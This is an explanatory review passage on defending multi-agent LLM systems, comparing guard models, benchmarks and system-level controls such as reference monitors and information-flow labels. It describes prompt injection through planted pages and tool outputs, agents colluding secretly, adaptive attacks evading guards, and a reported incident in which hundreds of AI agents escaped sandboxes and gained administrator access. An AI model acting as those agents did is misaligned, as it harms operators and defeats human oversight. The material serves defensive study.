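Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely decision and the runner-up. If σ is 0.1 and the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the limit is about 0.13. One neighbour could misreport its number by 0.1 without exceeding the limit. If two neighbours each did so, the combined shift would be 0.14 and the guarantee would no longer apply.

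The theorem holds only if the attacker can do no more than shift numbers slightly. This may be reasonable for aircraft that report their positions, but an account number is wrong if even one digit differs. Repeated queries also detect only inconsistency, so a neighbour that always gives the same false answer can pass. To save computation, the method takes fewer samples from agents whose answers vary little, which would include such a neighbour.

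### Four ways in which interaction can matter

A failure in a multi-agent system may have nothing to do with interaction. Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, partly by asking what would happen if the agents were not connected. An *inherited* failure would stay much the same. An *amplified* failure could still occur, but interaction makes it more likely, longer lasting or more damaging. A failure *created by combination* would disappear. An *inherently multi-agent* failure concerns a property that exists only between agents, such as the independence of their votes, so removing the connection would also remove the property that needs protection.

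The table applies these categories to the office system.

| Role of interaction | Example | Could a better guard on each agent fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The executor writes a fake invoice for a user, as it would if it worked alone | Yes, if the guard recognises such requests |
| Amplified | A planted page misleads the researcher, and the executor then pays the wrong account | Partly, by stopping more attacks at the start |
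| Created by combination | Travel dates and home addresses together reveal empty houses | No, if each guard judges one acceptable message |
| Inherently multi-agent | Researchers who should compare hotels independently agree in secret to favour one | No, since independence is not a property of any one message |

A better guard therefore helps most with failures that depend least on interaction between agents. For amplified failures, the benefit depends on how much of the damage comes from the first mistake rather than from the access other agents provide. If a guard on the researcher halves the number of planted pages that succeed, it also halves the number of payments they cause, but each remaining payment is as large as before.

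Interaction can also make a system safer. The researcher's summary may leave out a malicious instruction, or the planner may detect an absurd price. The categories apply only to separate agents that can affect one another. A planner and an executor count as a multi-agent system even if both run on the same model, but ten copies of a prompt inside SmoothLLM do not.

### The case for a guard on every message

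An operator who controls the whole office system could put a guard on every message and give each guard more context, which would solve some of the problems above. A guard that received the hotel's web page with the payment order could detect that the account number came from an outside source. One that received both the travel dates and the address list could detect what they reveal together. Exchange classifiers already use this idea within a single conversation.

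More checks also mean more wrong stops. With a false-flag rate of 0.38% and independent errors, a job with 100 checks has a 32% chance of a wrong stop, the same as for a chatbot user who sends 100 harmless requests. The chatbot user can rephrase a question, but a wrong stop in the office system could leave the staff with flights and no hotel. To keep the risk below 1% per job, each check would need a false-flag rate of about 0.01%. Messages within a job resemble one another, so the errors would cluster. Most jobs might run without a wrong stop, while those on sensitive subjects stopped repeatedly.

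Giving a guard more context also requires more computation. If a job produces 100 messages of 200 tokens each, and the guard rereads the full record with every new message, it processes about a million tokens, compared with 20,000 if it reads each message once. A guard that stores its earlier calculations could avoid much of this computation. A short harmful passage can also be harder to detect in a longer record, as Google found with probes that averaged their scores over a whole prompt.

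Even a guard with the full record lacks facts from outside it, such as the hotel's real account number. If an attacker gives half of a task to another company's model, the guard can't monitor that half. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their strictest impossibility result would not apply to filters with access to both inputs and outputs, but they expected attackers to get past such filters by splitting requests. Secret cooperation is also hard to detect from messages alone, because two agents can coordinate through text that looks normal.

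A guard that receives messages from several agents and can stop a payment is a system-level defence, even if its classifier is Llama Guard. But the guard is still a language model that reads text an attacker may have written, and giving it more context exposes it to more of that text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. This is unproven, but the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues are a good reason not to let a payment depend on a guard model alone.

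## What have tests of multi-agent systems found?

A guard loses protection in a group of agents if it stops a smaller share of attacks there than it does around one agent. To measure this, a researcher needs four success rates for the same attack: on one agent and on the group, each with and without the guard. If u is the success rate without the guard and g is the rate with it, then

share of attacks stopped = 1 − g/u

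Suppose a guard cuts the success rate of attacks from 40% to 10% on one agent and from 60% to 15% on a group. In both cases it stops 75% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, so its protection carries over fully, even though more attacks get through in the group. If the group's rate fell only to 45%, the guard would stop just 25% of those attacks, and most of its protection would be lost. A researcher who tested only the guarded group would find the 45% rate but couldn't tell whether the guard works badly between agents or would have missed the same attacks on one agent.

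The main published tests each supply only some of these figures.

### One agent compared with five groups

In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to a single agent and to five arrangements of agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The study tested the model's own refusal training, not a separate guard.

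In the three centralised arrangements, a coordinating agent plans the job and hands parts of it to specialists, such as a web browser agent and a programmer agent. In the two decentralised ones, the agents pass work among themselves. The tasks came from four public test sets:

- RedCode asks agents to run harmful code.
- Agent Security Bench (ASB) adds an instruction to the user's request that tries to replace the original task.
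- SafeArena sets harmful tasks on copies of real websites.
- AgentHarm sets openly harmful tasks that need tools.

Another model, GPT-4.1, sorted the results into immediate refusals, refusals after work had begun, failed attempts and completed tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that each system completed, with the percentage it refused at either stage in brackets.

| System | RedCode | ASB | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
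|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 63 (28) | 82 (7) | 46 (20) | 57 (40) |
| Magentic-One, centralised | 84 (4) | 93 (3) | 34 (30) | 29 (56) |
| LangGraph, centralised | 53 (12) | 76 (23) | 17 (58) | 19 (80) |
| OpenAI Agents, centralised | 70 (7) | 71 (20) | – | 21 (88) |
| Swarm, decentralised | 73 (7) | 99 (0) | 16 (53) | 66 (24) |
| LangGraph, decentralised | 25 (35) | 84 (6) | 18 (48) | 28 (63) |

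The groups completed more harmful tasks than the single agent in seven of the 19 comparisons and fewer in the other 12. All four groups tested on SafeArena completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent, while three of the five tested on RedCode completed more. The centralised LangGraph system completed fewer than the single agent on every test set. These results show that refusal training can weaken in a group, but not that it generally does. On RedCode, GPT-4o refused 28% of tasks alone and only 4% in Magentic-One.

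A low completion rate can also come from incompetence. On RedCode, the centralised LangGraph system completed fewer tasks than the single agent but also refused fewer. It tried and failed at 35% of the tasks, compared with 10% for the single agent. Those failures aren't reliable protection, because a more capable model might complete the same tasks.

The rise from 57% to 66% with Swarm on AgentHarm could be due to chance, because the percentages imply that the test had fewer than 200 tasks. The published outcomes for OpenAI Agents on AgentHarm add up to 113%, so at least one is wrong. The completion rate for OpenAI Agents would still be well below the single agent's after any plausible correction.

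### Which agent refuses

Arora and colleagues also recorded where each refusal occurred and whether the rest of the system then stopped. On AgentHarm, the coordinating agent stopped 79% of tasks in LangGraph and 87% in OpenAI Agents, usually before any specialist had started work. In Magentic-One it stopped only 3%. When Magentic-One's planning step produced a refusal instead of a plan, the software had no rule for halting, so it called the next agent. The specialists then stopped 52% of the tasks.

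Other refusals had no effect. In OpenAI Agents, the planner refused 44% of the ASB tasks, but another agent continued with them anyway. The model's refusal training worked in these cases, but the surrounding software did not stop the job. A rule that ends the job when the planner refuses would fix this without changing the model.

The researchers attribute part of Magentic-One's weakness to the way it divides work. Its coordinator gives the web agent one small action at a time, such as opening a page or clicking a button, whereas LangGraph's hands over a whole subtask. When the task was to set up a hostile forum about an actor, LangGraph's web agent recognised the purpose and refused, while Magentic-One's web agent received only a series of instructions to click. Across SafeArena, no agent objected in 66% of Magentic-One's runs, compared with 30% of LangGraph's.

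This fits the idea that an agent can't refuse a harmful purpose it doesn't know about. But the two systems also differ in how they plan and in the order they present text to the model, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of small instructions. Magentic-One completed fewer SafeArena tasks than the single agent, which knew the whole purpose from the start.

The comparison with one agent has a similar weakness. The single agent alternated between reasoning and acting, whereas LangGraph's coordinator first listed the relevant facts and wrote a plan. That coordinator made nearly all of LangGraph's refusals on AgentHarm. A single agent with the same planning instructions might have refused just as often, in which case the improvement would have come from the instructions rather than from having several agents.

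The result also depends on the model. Arora and colleagues repeated two of the tests with Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model. In LangGraph, the coordinator stopped 43% of AgentHarm tasks, down from 79%, but the specialists stopped 38%, up from 5%, so the total barely changed. In OpenAI Agents, the total share of tasks stopped fell from 90% to 65%. On RedCode, no agent objected in 99% of Magentic-One's runs and 90% of LangGraph's. An operator who changes the model inside a tested system therefore needs to test it again.

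### Attacks on groups of four agents

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of attacks and models, but only on groups of agents. They built four-agent systems for five fields: education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The legal system, for example, has agents for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. The benchmark contains 100 harmless tasks and 300 attacks, with ten attacks of each of six types in every field.

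The researchers ran the attacks on ten models using AutoGen, a software package for building groups of agents. They compared Magentic-One, which uses a central planner, with groups whose agents take turns in a fixed order and groups whose agents choose who goes next. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded across the ten models.

| Attack | Central planner | Fixed turns | Chosen turns |
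|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction added to the user's request | 82 | 79 | 68 |
| Request that falsely claims authority | 78 | 80 | 82 |
| Instruction hidden in a tool's output | 27 | 56 | 52 |
| One agent gives false or useless answers | 44 | 47 | 47 |
| Two agents contradict each other | 10 | 23 | 14 |
| Two agents work together secretly | 4 | 13 | 3 |

The central planner helped most against instructions hidden in a tool's output, roughly halving their success rate. The systems with a central planner refused only about 4% of these attacks, and another 69% failed without a refusal. The planner may have kept the agents on their original task, but the model's refusal training seems to have contributed little.

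Secret cooperation looks rare partly because the researchers counted a success only if both agents used their harmful tools. With GPT-4o and fixed turns, both did so in 6% of cases, but at least one did in 48%. The 6% figure is the relevant one if a plan needs both agents, and the 48% figure is if either agent's action would do damage by itself.

Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that groups of agents have risks beyond those of their individual members. This is true by definition for secret cooperation, which needs at least two agents. But the most successful attacks in the table, false authority and instructions added to the user's request, also work on a single agent. Arora and colleagues' single GPT-4o agent carried out 82% of the added instructions in ASB. In TAMAS, GPT-4o groups built with AutoGen carried out 78% to 92% of attacks of a similar type. GPT-4o groups built with CrewAI,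 another package, carried out 38% with a central planner and 22% without one. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a group can have the same weakness as its underlying model and that the group's design can reduce it. TAMAS doesn't run its tests on single agents or evaluate defences, so it gives only one of the four success rates needed to judge a guard.

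The success rates may also overstate the danger to a real system. For several of the attacks, the researchers gave the agents ready-made tools that simulate the harmful action, such as poisoning a news agency's data. A real office system would probably have no tool for such an action, so an attacker would have to misuse a legitimate one, such as the payment service.

GPT-4o judged some of the outcomes. Measured against the researchers' own verdicts on 140 records, its average F1 score was 89 out of 100, but only 80 for agents that give false answers and 75 for agents that contradict each other. The figures for attacks from inside the group are therefore less reliable than those for added instructions, which the researchers could check from which tools the agents had used.

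### Which arrangement did best

To compare arrangements, Kavathekar and colleagues calculated a safety score for each type of attack:

safety = A₁ + ½A₂ − ½A₃ − A₄

Here A₁ is the percentage of attacks that the system refused at once, A₂ the percentage it refused after starting, A₃ the percentage it attempted without success, and A₄ the percentage that succeeded. Failed attempts count against the system, because a system that fails by accident has not recognised the harm. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100, averaged them over the six attacks, and combined this average (S) with the system's performance on harmless tasks (P):

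overall score = 2SP / (S + P)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of safety and performance, which is low if either number is low, so a system can't score well by refusing everything. With GPT-4o, the central planner scored higher on both than fixed turns did. It scored 37 for safety and 79% for performance, or 50 overall, while fixed turns scored 25 for safety and 49% for performance, or 33 overall.

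The researchers also tested seven of the models in CrewAI and found it safer than AutoGen. They suggest this is because CrewAI assigns tasks to agents at the start instead of during the job. But its lead over AutoGen's central planner depends on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which refused far more often in CrewAI. The other six models have an average safety score of 30.5 with CrewAI's central planner and 30.9 with AutoGen's. The evidence favours a central planner over fixed turns, but it doesn't show that either package is safer.

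Both benchmarks used models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may refuse more of these tasks but also complete more of the ones they attempt, and neither benchmark can show which change has the larger effect.

### Tests of guards and smoothing between agents

In *Agents Under Siege*, Khan, Tan and colleagues (2025) attacked networks of agents with optimised prompts and reported that variants of Llama Guard and PromptGuard did not stop the attack. This is direct evidence that those guards can fail in a network, but it doesn't show that the network caused the failure, since the guards might also miss the same prompts in an ordinary chat.

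*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studied instructions that look harmless individually but cause harm when a system combines them. Attacks of this kind are the most likely to get past a guard that judges one message at a time. In their survey *When Safe Agents Fail Together*, Yang and colleagues single out this experiment because it tested the instructions both separately and in combination, which shows whether the combination is responsible for the harm.

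The survey also cites *Lying with Truths* (2026), in which one side gave a group reports that were each true but together led the group to a false belief. Checking each report for false statements would not stop such an attack.

No published study appears to have tested SmoothLLM, or any other defence that smooths text, between agents. In the closest work, by Hu, Dong and colleagues, smoothed agents exchange numbers and try to agree on a common value. Their results are little guide to how SmoothLLM would handle a jailbreak that one agent passes to another in words.

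A direct test would not be hard to design. A researcher could send the same attack suffixes to two agents equally protected by SmoothLLM, to one directly and to the other through another agent that summarises messages. If fewer attacks succeeded through the summarising agent, the summaries would be destroying suffixes, and if more succeeded, they would probably be turning gibberish into readable instructions. Running both versions without SmoothLLM would give the success rates for undefended agents.

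### How often researchers remove the interaction

Yang and colleagues audited the 44 works in their survey whose main purpose is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 42 test an attack or another kind of failure, and only 16 of the 42 also test a defence.

For 21 of the works, a comparison with a single agent would show whether interaction made a failure worse or left it unchanged. Only six make that comparison, including Arora and colleagues' study. The other 15 show that an attack succeeds against a group, but not whether it would also have succeeded against a single agent.

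Some failures, such as agents secretly coordinating their votes, have no single-agent version. In these cases, a researcher can keep the group and change only the relevant relationship, for instance by cutting the link between two agents. Yang and colleagues found 36 works that needed such a comparison and 12 that had one. Some works appear in both counts because one work can study several failures.

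The audit counts works that compare attacks on one agent with attacks on a group, even if they test no guard. Arora and colleagues' work, for example, makes this comparison without testing a guard. At most six of the 44 works could therefore contain all four success rates for attacks that also work on one agent, and the true number may be zero. The claim that guards lose their protection in groups rests mainly on arguments about what a guard can read, supported by experiments that each test only part of the claim.

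Combining results from different works can't fill the gap. Thirteen of the 44 works calculate an attack success rate, but they count different events. A rate of 60% might mean that an attack reached 60% of agents in one work and that it spoiled 60% of jobs in another. Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they are counting, for example by reporting a rate per agent, per message or per run.

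In 42 of the 44 works, the group is also fixed, so no agent joins or leaves during a run. In the other two, the system can create a limited number of new agents. An attack that depends on a newcomer gaining the group's trust would rarely appear in these tests.

Yang and colleagues identified code, data or other materials for 31 of the works, so other researchers could often make the missing comparisons by adding a single-agent version or a guard to an existing experiment.

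### Cases where interaction lowered the risk

A single agent completed 46% of harmful SafeArena tasks, while systems of several agents completed between 16% and 34%. This is the clearest measured case of a group being safer than one agent. Arora and colleagues suggest that decentralised systems did well because each agent had the full context and could refuse independently. But the centralised LangGraph system did about as well, so full context for every agent can't be the whole explanation.

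A second agent can also correct a mistake by the first. On the AgentHarm benchmark, Magentic-One's specialist agents stopped about half of the tasks after its planning step had failed to stop them. This works only when the specialist has enough information about the task's purpose to judge whether it is harmful.

TAMAS also tested an agent that used only persuasion to mislead the others, and it failed with every model, in every field and in every arrangement. Other studies in Yang and colleagues' survey found that one persuasive member could sway a group debate, so whether persuasion works probably depends on whether the group is carrying out a task or debating an answer.

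In AutoDefense, which Zeng, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, several agents work together to filter one model's replies for signs of a jailbreak. It is a counterexample to the idea that adding agents always adds risk. But its agents only judge text and don't carry out the user's task, so AutoDefense is in effect an output guard made up of several agents. Its success would not show that the same guard could protect a planner and an executor from each other's mistakes.

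### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved far more agents than the four in each TAMAS system. METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack.

If OpenAI is right that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, the incident shows the danger of running capable agents without those safeguards and is not an example of a guard model failing between agents. OpenAI's test is only weak evidence that the safeguards would work in large groups of agents, because the company tested its own safeguards after the event, when it already knew what the agents had done.

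## What do checks on the whole system add?

A guard on each agent can miss an attack that passes between agents, so some defences also cover the connections. Such a defence may check every channel that carries text, use the pattern of messages to find compromised agents, or restrict what agents can do regardless of what they have read. In the office that books staff trips, it could scan the researcher's report before the planner receives it, disconnect the researcher if it behaves oddly, or refuse to pay any account whose number came from a website.

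### Checking every channel

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, placed the same check at six points in a system with a planner, three workers, a tool and a shared memory. The checks cover the user's request, the planner's instructions, tool results, stored notes, the workers' answers and the combined answer. Each one compares the text with a fixed list of 20 phrases typical of attacks. A small program turns every sentence and phrase into an embedding that represents its meaning, and calculates

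risk = max cos(e(s), e(b)), over every sentence s in the text and every phrase b on the list

ChannelGuard blocks the text if the risk score is 0.60 or more. If the score is between 0.42 and 0.60, it passes on only the first two sentences. It scores each sentence separately, so a long harmless passage can't lower the score of a hostile sentence. A check takes about five milliseconds and needs no language model, but the full system also has Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate each worker's answer five times.

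The researchers recorded which layer first stopped each attack across more than 5,700 runs with five models. The table shows what happened to 90 attacks hidden in tool results or memory when ChannelGuard was off.

| Model | Stopped by provider's filter | Stopped by the model | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
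| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 84 | 6 |

Four of the systems have a perfect score of zero on these attacks, but GPT-5's depends largely on a filter that the operator doesn't control. If the operator moved from GPT-5 on Azure to Llama, the score would stay at zero, but malicious instructions in the user's own prompt would succeed 77% of the time instead of 33%.

ChannelGuard's checks stopped all 90 attacks on both Llama and Qwen. This made no difference to the outcome for Llama, which had already handled every attack itself. ChannelGuard also stopped all 150 attacks that came only through tool results, but just two of those had succeeded without it. Its main advantage here is that the operator can inspect the checks and keep them when the model changes.

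ChannelGuard's largest improvement was against malicious instructions in the user's prompt, where it cut the attack success rate from 80% to 3% on Qwen and from 77% to 10% on Llama. Nearly all of this came from the check on the user's request, which is in effect an ordinary input guard, and not from the checks between agents. When the researchers removed the input guard, the rates went back up to 73% on Qwen and 77% on Llama.

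ChannelGuard did almost nothing against attackers who knew its phrase list and reworded their instructions. These attacks succeeded 60% of the time on Qwen and 57% on Llama, compared with 63% and 57% with no defence. SmoothLLM, applied only to the user's prompt, reduced these rates to 13% and 17%, and a classifier based on Claude reduced both to zero. These two model-level defences recognised reworded attacks better, but neither covered tool results or memory.

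Each of these rates comes from only 30 questions, and the tool was simulated. ChannelGuard raised no false alarms on the two open models, but a guard that wrongly flags nearly 10% of harmless requests could also raise none in a sample of 30.

### Adding rules about each agent's role

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) combines guards inside each agent with rules about what agents may send one another. The local guards look for hostile instructions in user messages and tool results, and check whether important actions fit the user's request. The developer writes a charter for each agent that sets out its role, its tools, and the formats and subjects of the messages it may handle. Ordinary code checks whether a message's format and route are permitted, and a language model checks whether the message fits the agent's role. MAS-Guard can then allow or block the message, send the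 agent feedback, or ask the user to confirm.

In one test, a task about a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records. The local guards allowed the request, but the role check blocked it because it went beyond the agent's charter.

Across six benchmarks, MAS-Guard reduced successful attacks by 82.3% with GPT-5.6-Terra, 86.3% with Muse-Glimmer-30B and 71.5% with Grok-4.3, and none of the three models became significantly worse at harmless tasks. Kachuee and colleagues also tested MAS-Guard's parts separately with GPT-5.6-Terra. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on five of the benchmarks and on all six together. Of the five, ASB and OverThink use single agents and the other three use groups. OverThink tests attacks meant to make a model waste computation, ACIArena tests instructions that spread between agents, and AgentLeak tests leaks of private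 information.

| Protection | ASB | OverThink | ACIArena | AgentLeak | TAMAS | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 34.5 | 24.0 | 23.1 | 7.6 | 27.1 |
| Local guards only | 15.0 | 0.0 | 23.8 | 10.2 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Coded rules only | 44.7 | 33.4 | 22.3 | 22.8 | 7.3 | 26.4 |
| Role checks only | 36.6 | 34.6 | 12.0 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| All three | 13.2 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

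The local guards look almost sufficient by themselves in the last column partly because more than half of the attacks it covers were on single agents. On ACIArena, the local guards stopped only about 1% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the role checks stopped half. Similarly, LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate from 44.6% to 19.6% on ASB but only from 24.0% to 22.7% on ACIArena.

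This is some of the most direct evidence that guards can protect less well between agents. It isn't conclusive, because the benchmarks use different attacks and the guards may be worse at recognising those in ACIArena.

MAS-Guard may also perform worse in real use than in its benchmark tests. A language model wrote the charters after reading sample cases from each benchmark, but a real operator would not have samples of future attacks. The attacks came from existing benchmarks, so they were not adapted to MAS-Guard. MAS-Guard also relies on the software that connects the agents to be trustworthy. If one agent belongs to another company, MAS-Guard can check the messages that agent exchanges but not what it does internally.

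### Looking for compromised agents

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, treated the group as a network, with agents as points and messages as links. After each round of conversation, a program turns everything an agent has said into an embedding, h, and every link's messages into another, e. A graph neural network, a model designed for data about networks, then updates each agent's embedding using those of the agents that write to it:

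new hᵢ = combine(hᵢ, aggregate of ψ(hⱼ, eᵢⱼ) over every agent j that sends messages to i)

In G-Safeguard, a learned function ψ combines the sender's embedding with the link's embedding. After several updates, the network estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of any agent it flags, so that agent can still receive messages but can no longer influence the others.

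In one test, GPT-4o-mini agents arranged in a chain answered common-sense questions while some members spread false information. After three rounds, 45.9% of the agents gave wrong or malicious answers without G-Safeguard, compared with 27.5% with it. The share was 29.1% at the start, so G-Safeguard stopped the spread but probably did little to reduce ordinary mistakes. A detector trained on groups of eight also worked in a group of 65, where it reduced the share from 50.8% to 11.5%.

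The results were worse for attacks through tools when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In all four arrangements tested, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it. When one agent sat at the centre, the share rose from 16.7% to 25.0%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prevent the first compromise, because it needs to observe an agent's messages before it can flag the agent. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) showed that detectors that rely on message embeddings can fail altogether when malicious messages resemble harmless ones.

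### Limiting what agents may do

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that operators should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs. A separate program, called a reference monitor, checks each action the model requests against a written policy. Only an authorised person can set the policy, so nothing on a web page can widen an agent's permissions. The monitor blocks a forbidden action whether the cause is an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims.

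The argument rests on five established principles of computer security:

- Each agent has only the permissions its task requires.
- Every request passes through the monitor, with no way round it.
- Nobody can tamper with the monitor or its policy.
- The policy covers where information may go, as well as who may read it.
- The design allows for people who approve the wrong thing or write a faulty rule.

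In the office, the monitor could let the executor pay only approved accounts, up to a fixed sum. The planted web page could still mislead the researcher and the planner, but the monitor would block the payment.

The policy is harder to write for an agent than for an ordinary program. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, whereas an agent's task changes with each request. Rules such as "do not share sensitive data" also depend on context, and nobody has a reliable way to turn them into code. A language model could interpret the rules case by case, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects this for the monitor itself, because nobody can prove that the model would apply a policy consistently.

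Permissions also don't control what an agent does with information it already has. Information-flow control addresses this by attaching labels to data that stay with it as it moves. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes between confidentiality labels, which keep secrets from unauthorised recipients, and integrity labels, which keep untrusted data from influencing important actions. An integrity label on the hotel's web page would pass to the researcher's report and then to the planner's order, so the monitor could refuse the payment.

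### Separating the plan from untrusted data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies these ideas to a single agent. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its design, which would handle a hotel booking in four steps.

1. A planning model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program that finds a hotel, extracts its price and account number, and pays the deposit.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the web page to a second, quarantined model that has no tools and can only return the price and account number.
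3. The interpreter tags both values with their source and with who may read them.
4. Before the payment, a policy checks the tags and either allows or refuses it.

A hidden command on the page can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the page. But the command can still make the quarantined model return a false account number. CaMeL then blocks the payment only if its policy forbids paying account numbers taken from websites, so its protection depends on someone having written the right rule.

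*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing about as many tasks. In its own tests, *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defences that filter or alter prompts. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's plans use a form of Python, a language with features that make it hard to prove where information will go.

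A group of agents complicates the design, because a value can lose its tags when one agent sends it to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines injections that pass between agents this way. *SafeFlow* (2026) combines messages and tool records into one graph, then applies fixed rules to it to track data across the whole group. But language models supply some of the information in the graph, so two runs of the same job can lead to different verdicts.

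### The cost in usefulness

Labels tend to spread until they block ordinary work. When a language model reads several sources at once, nobody can yet tell which sources influenced its answer, so the answer has to carry the labels of all of them. If the planner reads one untrusted web page, everything it writes afterwards may count as untrusted.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this process for thousands of random tasks, without using language models. They measured the share of tool calls that created or carried a sensitive label. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing messages through a central agent raised this share by about five percentage points compared with the best possible layout. A central planner helped against hidden instructions in TAMAS, so the same arrangement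 can limit one risk while making labels spread further.

The spread was smallest when every agent was connected directly to every other, but this layout creates many more links to monitor. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, or 10 for five agents and 190 for 20. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the spread. No layout prevented it completely, because some steps need sensitive data.

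An operator therefore has to allow exceptions. Declassification releases a specific piece of secret information, and endorsement lets the system treat a specific piece of untrusted data as trusted. An employee might phone the hotel and then endorse its account number. But if the system asks for approval too often, employees may start to approve requests without checking them.

Kachuee and colleagues' comparison included FIDES, a flow-control system that keeps untrusted data out of the planner's input. FIDES reduced successful attacks from 24.0% to 1.2% on ACIArena and from 23.1% to zero on AgentLeak, better than MAS-Guard on both. On ASB, where some attacks arrive in the user's own request, it only reduced them from 44.6% to 39.3%. Across all six benchmarks, the system with FIDES also completed significantly fewer harmless tasks than the unguarded system.

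### Two objections to relying on the system

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends using a reference monitor alongside better models and guards, with the monitor making the final decision about protected actions. Some researchers think that better models and guards will be enough without the added burden of a monitor. The paper accepts that guards can greatly reduce successful attacks, but argues that a model has to guess what an ambiguous instruction permits and may behave differently when an attacker changes the wording. Attackers can also defeat a model and its guard together.

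Others doubt that any system can contain a sufficiently capable agent. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had put agents in separate sandboxes (closed environments with restricted network access). The agents used a shared service for downloading software to communicate with one another and reach the internet, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the sandboxes broke its principles. The service made requests that no monitor checked, let information pass between agents that should have been isolated, and gave them more access than they needed.

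This explains how the containment failed, but almost any escape could be described afterwards as a failure to fully apply some principle. The reply would be stronger with an example of a large system that applies all five principles and withstands capable agents. Written policies have one clear advantage over a guard model. If the monitor works correctly, removing a permission can't make a previously forbidden action possible, whereas retraining a guard to catch one attack may make it miss another.

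### Five questions for a system-level defence

Yang and colleagues propose judging any defence by which attack path it covers, what it observes, how it intervenes, what it must trust and how the system recovers. The table applies these questions to the main examples.

| Question | ChannelGuard | MAS-Guard | G-Safeguard | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path covered | Text that resembles known attacks, in any of six channels | Messages and actions of users, agents and tools | Spread of hostile messages through a group | Untrusted data that could affect one agent's actions |
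| What it observes | One piece of text at a time | Each event, its context and the agent's role | What every agent has said, and to whom | The plan and the origin of each value |
| Intervention | Blocks or shortens the text | Gives feedback, asks the user or blocks | Cuts a flagged agent's outgoing links | Refuses a tool call before it happens |
| What it trusts | The phrase list and the operator's software | The connecting software, the charters and the guard model | Complete message records and the trained detector | The interpreter, the policy and the user's request |
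| Recovery | Leaves planted notes in memory, but checks them at each reading | Cannot undo completed actions | Does not correct agents already misled | Does not repair false data stored earlier |

None of the four undoes damage that an attack has already done, and Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less often than prevention. They also warn that blocking one route doesn't protect a system if the attacker can take another. For example, CaMeL might stop a false account number from reaching the executor, but an employee could still copy it from the researcher's report and make the payment by hand.

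The row on trust shows where model-level guards are still necessary. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if an employee asks for a convincing fraudulent invoice, the interpreter treats the resulting plan as legitimate. Only the model's refusal training or a guard that judges content is likely to stop it. MAS-Guard's role checks depend on a language model that reads messages, so they could share other guard models' weakness to adaptive attacks.

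Guards and fixed limits can also make up for each other's failures. Suppose attackers send the office 100 false account numbers and a guard catches 80 of them. A limit of €500 per payment would keep the loss from the other 20 to at most €10,000. Without the guard, the office would have to set the limit too low to pay for hotels.
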